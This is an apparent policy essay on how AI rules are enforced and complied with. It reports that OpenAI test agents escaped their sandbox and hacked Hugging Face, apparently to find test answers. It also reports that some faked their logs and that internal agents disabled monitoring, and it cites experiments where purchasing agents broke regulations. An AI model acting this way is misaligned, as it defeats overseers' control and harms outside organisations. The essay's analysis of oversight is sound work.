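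Some violations come from ignorance. Shimshack describes a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who knew the rules well had 28% higher compliance than those who didn't. Farmers who wanted to comply may have made more effort to learn the rules, but another study found more violations at facilities that faced more complex rules, and those facilities hadn't chosen their rules. This supports starting with advice for small employers that buy hiring software. The argument is weaker for frontier developers, which write their own safety frameworks and can hardly claim not to understand them.

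Attitudes and social pressure also matter. Shimshack reports that managers of paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all felt public pressure to control pollution, and that mills whose managers took the environment seriously invested in better equipment. In Indonesia, where there was little formal regulation at the time, factories' pollution was strongly related to the income and education of people living nearby. Richer people may have moved away from dirty factories, so this doesn't prove that neighbours forced factories to clean up. People harmed by AI systems are often scattered and may not know which system harmed them, so it is harder for them to apply pressure.

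Ishwardat and colleagues found that knowledge, social norms and a belief in the rules influenced behaviour more than fear of punishment or practical resources did. But fear and duty can be hard to separate. A manager may feel a duty to obey a rule partly because everyone else does, and they may obey it partly because the regulator punishes those who don't.

In a 2005 survey of American companies in several industries, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan found that most had taken some action after hearing about a penalty against another company. They concluded that such news reminded companies to check their own procedures and reassured them that competitors couldn't get away with cheating. They also concluded that it seldom frightened companies into obeying, since most already complied for other reasons.

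That reassurance could matter a great deal to frontier developers. A developer may be willing to spend $50 million and two weeks on safety tests if its rivals do the same, but not if it thinks they are skipping theirs. A regulator could help by checking whether every frontier developer had run the same promised tests and publishing which developers had. Each developer would then know whether its rivals had done the tests, even in a year when the regulator fined nobody.

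## How AI companies have complied so far

Regulators have little experience of enforcing AI rules, and most of their cases against developers are still allegations. The longest compliance record for companies that use AI comes from New York City, which has regulated hiring software since 2023. The record for frontier developers begins in 2026.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. Every year, an independent auditor must check the tool for racial and gender bias. The employer must publish the audit and include a notice about the tool in its job listings. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for both at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

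The 95% of employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law, because some had no covered tool and the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether theirs counts. If half of the 391 employers used a covered tool, about 9% of those published an audit, but if only 30 did, the share was 60%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, because neither an employer without a tool nor one hiding its tool would have an audit on its website.

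New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The department had found one violation among 32 companies. The comptroller's team found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

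The comptroller's findings are about the department, and nobody has proved the 17 violations. If all 17 were real, the department caught only about 6% of the violations at companies it had checked. The hypothetical deployer would obey the law only if it expected at least a 40% chance of punishment.

Complaints are a poor substitute for inspections here. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them. Unlike a worker injured by an unguarded saw, an applicant who never received a notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about. An employer that posts a sloppy audit is therefore easier to catch than one that posts nothing.

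The main problem in New York was detecting violations, and the law's vague scope made this harder. Higher fines would have achieved little while the department was missing nearly every violation. The city could instead require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses a tool the law covers. Failing to declare would then be a violation that anyone could see, and the department could check any "no" against the software sellers' customer lists.

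### The first complaint under California's SB 53

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

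OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and its internal safety advisers' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model. It also accepts that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests.

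The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

Outsiders can't easily determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. The complaint is stronger on timing, because OpenAI explained what its promise meant in a document released with the product. OpenAI's interpretation may well be sincere, but a promise does little to restrain a company that can decide what it means on the day of release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

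The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since sued OpenAI, but that case is mainly about the company's loss of control over AI agents.

A small group detected a possible violation within days by reading published documents, which is how SB 53 is supposed to work. The obstacle to enforcement was the legal definition, because the developer had written the rule and claimed the right to interpret it. The Attorney General's silence is weak evidence about the office's willingness to enforce the law, because prosecutors seldom discuss investigations. Even a successful case would have brought a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

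### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. AI agents running on these models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
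| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that someone has broken into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| August 3 | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| August 10 | A California official says that the attack did not have to be reported under SB 53 |
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 |
| September | California's Attorney General announces an investigation, and serves a subpoena on September 30 |
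| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

#### Who noticed and who told the public

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. About 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI learned of the attack later than Hugging Face, even though only OpenAI had the logs and the staff who designed the test.

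Both companies disclosed the attack voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But according to the news site Mission Local, Reuters journalists, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Voluntary disclosure therefore gives a poor picture of how often such incidents happen. Developers can also fail to report incidents because they don't detect them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

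#### Why SB 53 did not apply

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of catastrophe. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

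Mission Local reports that some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so the category for deceptive models, which doesn't require harm, might still have applied. KQED reads the law as excluding the incident because it happened during a safety evaluation. But the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. Even then, the state would have had to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

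Requiring OpenAI to report the attack would have added little, because the company announced it soon after working out what had happened. A duty to report earlier warning signs could have been more useful. If OpenAI had told the state about the irregular activity in May, officials might have asked about its test environment weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits.

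#### What investigators could examine

OpenAI set the terms of METR and Redwood Research's investigation. The investigators could study only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed problems in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. Their report could explain what the agents did, but it couldn't establish whether managers had ignored warnings, which an enforcer would need to know before deciding on a penalty.

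The attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, demanded more in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including earlier incidents and staff complaints about safeguards, and warned that courts could punish the company for failing to keep them if a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and asked it to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. No order required OpenAI to stop the tests. Stopping would have prevented another escape of this kind, but it would also have left OpenAI knowing less about what its models could do.

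#### The amendments OpenAI requested

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says OpenAI was the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

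OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents accessed five customer datasets. The word "could" might also cover failed attempts, which would be better than waiting for someone to get hurt. But the definition probably wouldn't cover another OpenAI model that escaped its test environment that summer and posted on GitHub, a public software-sharing site. An escape should count as an incident whatever the model does next, because it shows that the developer's controls failed.

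Critics saw the request as a convenient way for OpenAI to advertise how capable its unreleased models are, though a self-serving request can still be good policy. OpenAI made the request near the end of California's legislative session, which left little time to pass it that year.

In this case, the legal definition kept SB 53 from applying even after the attack was widely known. Detection was also a problem, because OpenAI had missed or underestimated the earlier signs. The size of SB 53's fines made no difference, because the state never reached the stage of imposing one for failing to report.

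### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler dates the requests to three weeks after the office's enforcement powers began. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes one line of inquiry into the safety of the most advanced models and another into copyright and transparency. The second focused on developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. Developers that give misleading answers risk a fine.

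The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

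The EU has acted quickly, so it seems willing to enforce the AI Act. The difficulty is again one of definition, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)). If the Act applies only once a developer puts a model on the European market, a developer could cause serious damage with an unreleased model without violating the Act. The requests don't establish that either company broke the law, but the companies' answers could help the AI Office decide whether to open a case.

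### State lawsuits under older laws

American states have meanwhile turned to consumer protection law, which predates AI regulation and doesn't depend on a definition of a frontier model or a critical safety incident. Florida sued first, in June 2026. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable although the chatbot had encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and harmed children. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

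Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release. No law assigns these responsibilities to named managers, so the state has to prove his involvement from the company's records and witnesses.

California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The state accuses the company of violating its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community as a whole. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed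 reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents it knew about. Some of the others may have been trivial, but investigators with legal powers learned of incidents that nobody could have detected from the company's public disclosures.

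California claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. If the state is right, a company under investigation can delay for weeks with little penalty. A daily fine for incomplete answers would make delay more expensive, provided a judge could quickly decide whether the state had asked for too much.

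The penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. If it instead found that the company had misled a million customers and counted each one as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Neither OpenAI nor other developers can know in advance which method a court would choose, so they have only a vague idea of what a violation might cost.

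California's other demands may matter more. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Taking away the profits would remove the gain from breaking the law, which a capped fine often can't do. An order could also require specific safeguards, and OpenAI would face further penalties for ignoring it.

General law has reached conduct that SB 53's reporting rules missed, and the states have shown they are willing to use it. Its weakness is that it gives developers little advance notice of what it requires. A developer can read in SB 53 that it must publish a framework, but can't look up how secure a test environment must be to avoid becoming a public nuisance. Like SB 53, laws against deception also give developers a reason to promise less.

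### Voluntary promises

Developers have weakened some of their most important voluntary commitments. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. The institute is a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year.

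Weakening a promise is different from breaking it, so the number of developers that have weakened theirs isn't a compliance rate. A company that withdraws its promise to pause just before a model reaches the danger level never breaks that promise. A measure of compliance should therefore count withdrawn promises as well as broken ones, and note how close the company was to having to act. Some changes may be justified, for example if a company finds a better test. But four leading developers moving in the same direction suggests that competition played a part, since a promise to pause puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals have dropped theirs.

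Noncompliance was easy to detect because the companies publish their commitments, but nobody could make them keep a voluntary promise. SB 53 changes this only slightly, because a developer can still rewrite its framework.

California made some of OpenAI's promises harder to withdraw than a policy posted on the company's website. OpenAI needed Attorney General Rob Bonta's approval to restructure its business in 2025, and he obtained a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). The agreement didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

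## How AI companies differ from factories and banks

Most evidence on deterrence comes from factories, mines and banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. A widely used AI model is closer to the financial product, since its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding ways around its safeguards. Continuous supervision, which is normal for large banks, therefore makes sense for frontier developers too. Other lessons from these industries are harder to apply, and some apply only to developers or only to deployers.

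### Eight developers and 20,000 deployers

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Suppose a state oversees eight of them and 20,000 deployers, and can carry out 200 inspections a year. If it picks deployers at random, each has a 1% chance of an inspection, so the fine and other losses must total 100 times the gain from a violation to deter it. The hypothetical deployer that saves $40,000 would have to lose $4 million, or 40 times its $100,000 fine.

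The same staff could watch the developers all year. If each inspection takes two people a week, 200 inspections take 400 weeks of work, or about nine full-time jobs, enough to station one inspector at each developer with one left over. A lone inspector would miss a lot, but could check whether each new model had gone through its promised tests. If inspectors found half of all skipped tests, losses of only twice the gain would be enough to deter skipping them, or $100 million for the hypothetical developer. The EU can impose a fine that large, but California can't for a single violation.

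The state has several ways to improve its odds of catching deployers that break the rule. The table assumes that 2,000 of the 20,000 deployers do so, and that inspecting or auditing a violator always exposes the violation and leads to punishment.

| How the state checks deployers | Chance of catching a violator | Loss needed to deter a $40,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random inspections | 1% | $4 million |
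| 200 inspections based on complaints and other signals, half of which find a violator | 5% | $800,000 |
| Software checks every deployer's records, and inspectors visit 200 of the companies it flags | 5.7% | $700,000 |
| Software checks every deployer's records, and every flagged company must undergo an audit | 60% | $67,000 |

The software in this example flags 60% of violators and 5% of compliant deployers. That comes to 1,200 violators and 900 compliant companies, far more than the inspectors can visit. Automated checks therefore add little to good targeting unless the state can follow up on all the results. The last row assumes it can, and the existing $100,000 fine then becomes large enough to deter violations. But at $10,000 an audit, the compliant companies would pay $9 million in total. The state could refund them, or ask every flagged company for an explanation before auditing it.

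Deployers could also falsify their records, so the state would need to spend some of its 200 inspections rechecking them. If the state reserves 40 inspections for random checks and bases the rest on complaints, a deployer whose applicants never complain has only about a 0.2% chance of being inspected. Targeting inspections raises the average chance of catching a violator but lowers it for violations that victims can't see.

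Business customers may be better placed to complain, because companies that build products on another company's model can notice when it doesn't behave as its developer claims. The EU's AI Office has a separate complaint channel for these companies, as well as channels for the public and for whistleblowers, according to the news site Forkast. The state could also inspect the sellers of hiring software. If 50 companies sold most of these tools, 200 inspections a year would cover each seller four times.

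Because deployers far outnumber developers, researchers can also learn more about how enforcement affects them. A state could inspect randomly chosen deployers and compare them with the rest, as OSHA's lotteries allowed researchers to do with workplaces. Eight developers are too few for a useful experiment of that kind, so lawmakers will have to keep relying on evidence from other industries and on individual cases.

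### Vague rules and rules that companies write

An AI inspector may have to decide whether a safeguard was "appropriate", often under a safety framework that the developer wrote, whereas a pollution inspector in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit. Reed and colleagues explain that even rules requiring a particular outcome tend to become less strict in practice. Good governance can reduce a risk but can't eliminate it, so regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for an isolated failure. The duty ends up closer to due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

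This weakens very large fines and prison sentences more than it weakens advice or publicity, because courts want a clear violation before they impose a heavy penalty. Legislators can avoid much of the problem by attaching penalties to facts an inspector can check.

Companies can also dispute whether a law covers them. Coverage under California's law depends on how much computing a developer used to train its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether that figure should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run that failed. Developers may try to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would then use scarce time auditing the calculation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount, for example $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending is easier to verify, and a spending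 threshold also lets the law address risks that don't depend on any one model, such as poor protection of research secrets.

Vague rules can cover too much of what deployers do. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media. An inspector could find violations of such a rule almost anywhere, and employers would struggle to tell which violations mattered.

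### Harms too rare to count

OSHA can tell whether inspections work by counting injuries, but AI catastrophes are too rare for a regulator to judge enforcement that way. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and good enforcement cuts it to 0.5%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 18% to about 10%. The most likely result would still be no catastrophe with or without enforcement, so the regulator couldn't see the difference. It would have to count skipped tests, stolen models and escapes from test environments instead. Inspections and incident reports therefore matter more for AI than for industries with frequent accidents, and lawsuits after a disaster are less useful.

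AI developers' ability to pay for a disaster has changed quickly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which used figures from mid-2025, judged that a $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt several AI start-ups. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $2 billion a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, so $20 billion is now about 15 weeks of revenue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) cites media reports that put the company's target valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

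Victims couldn't count on that revenue, though. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter and has nearly $900 billion in spending commitments. An engineered pandemic could also do far more than $20 billion of damage.

The insurance paper concludes that inability to pay probably isn't the main problem anyway. It asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and guesses that they wouldn't. This is an intuition, but it seems plausible for people who expect to win an enormous market. The paper still recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own together. (Its author works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.)

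Insurance makes companies pay a yearly premium for the risk of an unlikely disaster, and insurers have their own reasons to inspect their customers. But the premium may be too small to change behaviour. According to the paper, commercial insurance is limited to about $20 billion. If skipping tests added a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a loss that size, a fair premium would rise by $20 million, which is less than the $50 million the hypothetical developer saves. Insurance would add to the pressure from penalties but couldn't replace them.

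### The value of being first

An AI developer that skips tests may release its model first and keep the customers it wins, whereas a paper mill gains little by breaking a pollution rule two weeks before its competitors do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the developers race and 69 months under a common limit on research.

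In the model's main scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every developer devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research would reduce that to about 54%, and a common limit on capability research to about 4%. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only partly, so the benefit is much smaller. Gan concludes that the White House Accord won't slow the race, because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

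These percentages aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that developers in the model would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't prove that competition is why real developers move fast. It more reliably shows that a safety audit doesn't remove the reward for speed.

Self-interest may restrain AI companies to some extent. In the two-company model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, so the leader can benefit from pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. But Gan cites related work in which such restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their models' capabilities, which is another reason to inspect every developer.

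Even a fine based on revenue may be too small to offset what a developer gains by releasing ahead of its competitors. If the fine is 3% of yearly revenue and an early release gains the developer 1%, it will comply only if it expects at least a one-in-three chance of being fined. If the early release is worth more than 3%, even a certain fine won't deter it. Fast growth weakens the fine further when it is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and at that rate of growth, 3% of last year's revenue is only about 0.25% of this year's.

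Stop orders and compulsory waiting periods work better than fines against developers who break rules to get ahead, because they take away the lead. Deployers rarely gain as much from moving quickly. An employer that starts using a hiring tool a month early might save some staff time, but it won't dominate its industry as a result.

### Too few people who understand the technology

Engineering colleges in Gujarat could recheck a pollution reading, but far fewer people can judge whether a frontier developer tested its model properly, and many of them work for the developers. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began. That is little more than one person for each of the more than 30 developers that received the office's first requests for information, or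 five each if the office concentrated on eight frontier developers.

The EU AI Office had grown to about 165 people by August 2026, Forkast reports. A report by the think tank Pour Demain called for at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

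A shortage of experts weakens any tool that requires officials to prove a model is dangerous. It strengthens the case for tools that rely on what people inside the company know, such as whistleblower protection and signed statements. A regulator that can't evaluate a model can still notice that the head of testing refused to sign a statement about it.

AI could relieve some of the shortage. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggest that a regulator's AI system could answer companies' questions about the rules almost instantly, without revealing the companies' business secrets to human officials. But a regulator that uses a developer's model to inspect that developer would need a way to check the results.

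### Leaving the market

A factory owner who dislikes a new rule may need years to move. A developer can withhold its model from a country in a day. Suppose it cares only about money and fears that it might break a complicated rule by accident:

a company stays if m ≥ c + e × F

Here m is the developer's yearly profit from the market, c is the extra cost of complying there, e is the chance of punishment even if it tries to comply, and F is the fine. Suppose the hypothetical developer makes $60 million in profit in a small country, compliance costs $20 million, and the fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million. The developer leaves if it thinks the chance of being fined despite trying to comply is more than about 7%. If it made $2 billion in profit there, it would stay even if the fine were certain.

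Large fines and suspensions are therefore safer tools for the EU than for a small country acting alone. A small country could base its fines on local revenue, or accept test results from a larger jurisdiction so that complying costs little.

O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to exit. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) covers a study suggesting that similar rules delay the rollout of language models. If a developer stays away because it can't meet a reasonable safety standard, the rule is working as intended. But the developer's absence doesn't protect a country from a pathogen that somebody designs with the same model elsewhere.

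Governments may also compete to host developers. After the US restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). A government that hopes to attract a developer, or fears losing one, has a reason to be lenient with it. This is much less of a worry with deployers. A hospital in Denver won't move to avoid Colorado's law, and the state loses little if the hospital stops using a tool it can't check.

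### When an AI agent decides whether to comply

Research on deterrence assumes that a person decides whether to break the rule. Companies have begun to hand some of those decisions to AI agents, which can respond to penalties in unexpected ways. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models, each acting as a purchasing assistant for a fictional company. Each model had to choose a toner cartridge supplier. An environmental regulation required purchases above $1,000 to come from certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered faster.

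When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely but possible and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for its Gemma 4. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%.

The models whose behavior changed seem to have responded to the relative costs, much like the parents in the Israeli day-care study. A violation saved $2,400, while a 20% chance of the small fine would cost only $480 on average. But five of the twelve models complied every time even with the small fine. When the instructions only mentioned that a regulation existed, without saying what it required, the small fine cut compliance by 30 percentage points or more in at least five models, compared with two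 under the firm wording.

When the instructions said that another company had been fined, compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast under the small fine rose from 8% to 92%. Pressure from colleagues reduced compliance. With the vaguer wording, the small fine and a claim that the purchase was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked raised compliance, but restored it fully only in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

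The researchers ran each combination only 25 times, so a single percentage could easily be off by ten points. They also tested only one simulated purchase, mostly with models that companies can download and run themselves, and more capable models may behave differently. The small fine may instead have had its effect because the models interpreted the remark about unlikely audits as a hint that the company didn't take the rule seriously. If so, the experiment is better evidence about how to write instructions than about how to set fines.

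Deployers should state legal duties as firm requirements and leave out the odds of an audit. For models that react this way, Okamoto and colleagues recommend omitting the fines too. That may not be enough if an agent can look up the fines online, so the company should also block uncertified suppliers in its purchasing software. Employees shouldn't be able to remove the block just by claiming to be in a hurry.

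Regulators could test the agents directly. If thousands of deployers use the same few models, one laboratory test could reveal a weakness that would otherwise take thousands of inspections to find. Agents' violations may also be easier to detect than people's. In the experiment, 96% of the models' violations came with an explanation that mentioned the rule, so software that scans an agent's records could flag most of them.

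The law has not yet settled who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with agents, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. A company that deploys an agent shouldn't escape a penalty because the software made the decision, since the company chose the model, wrote the instructions and decided which purchases a person would review.

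### When companies don't know how to comply

A penalty gives a company a reason to comply, but the company may not know how. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the Texas bill would have required deployers to answer technical questions about AI systems that even expert researchers might struggle to answer. Frontier developers face harder problems, since nobody knows how to make a model that resists every attempt to misuse it. If nobody knows how to meet a standard, a larger fine will only encourage companies to hide their failures, leave the market or stop using AI. On this view, deterrence is the wrong approach, and governments should spend their money on research, guidance and technical standards.

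One counterargument is that penalties create demand for the knowledge companies lack. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make many compliance tasks cheap, such as running standard tests and writing reports, and point out that regulated companies will pay for anything that lowers their costs. Similarly, Tsoy concludes that businesses that bear the cost of a model's mistakes will pay more for a safer one, and that competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety.

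Even weak enforcement can create a market of this kind. With a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine, each of the 20,000 deployers expects to lose $1,000 a year by violating. Together they would pay up to $20 million a year for a product that removed the risk, which might be enough for a software company to build one. If the product cut the cost of checking a hiring tool from $40,000 to $500, the 1% chance would be enough to make a deployer comply. Without cheaper checks, the state would have to punish 40% of violators to get the same result, which would take 8,000 random inspections a year instead of 200.

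O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some AI rules take effect only once such a product exists. In their example, a rule on dangerous biological models would wait for an automated test that costs no more than $10,000 per model and is wrong at most 1% of the time. They admit that the danger could arrive before the test. That risk is acceptable for many rules on hiring software but hard to accept for biological weapons. They also suggest presuming that a company complied if it properly used an approved product. The state would then have to check the products carefully, because companies would prefer one that always passed them, just as Gujarat's plants preferred lenient auditors.

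Developers already have commercial reasons to stop people from misusing their models, and they still can't do it reliably, so demand for a solution doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one. Penalties should therefore apply mainly to steps that companies know how to take, such as running the promised tests, keeping records and telling job applicants about a hiring tool. Those steps also include postponing a release when the developer can't stop the model from helping someone build a biological weapon, and going back to reading applications when an employer can't check its hiring software.
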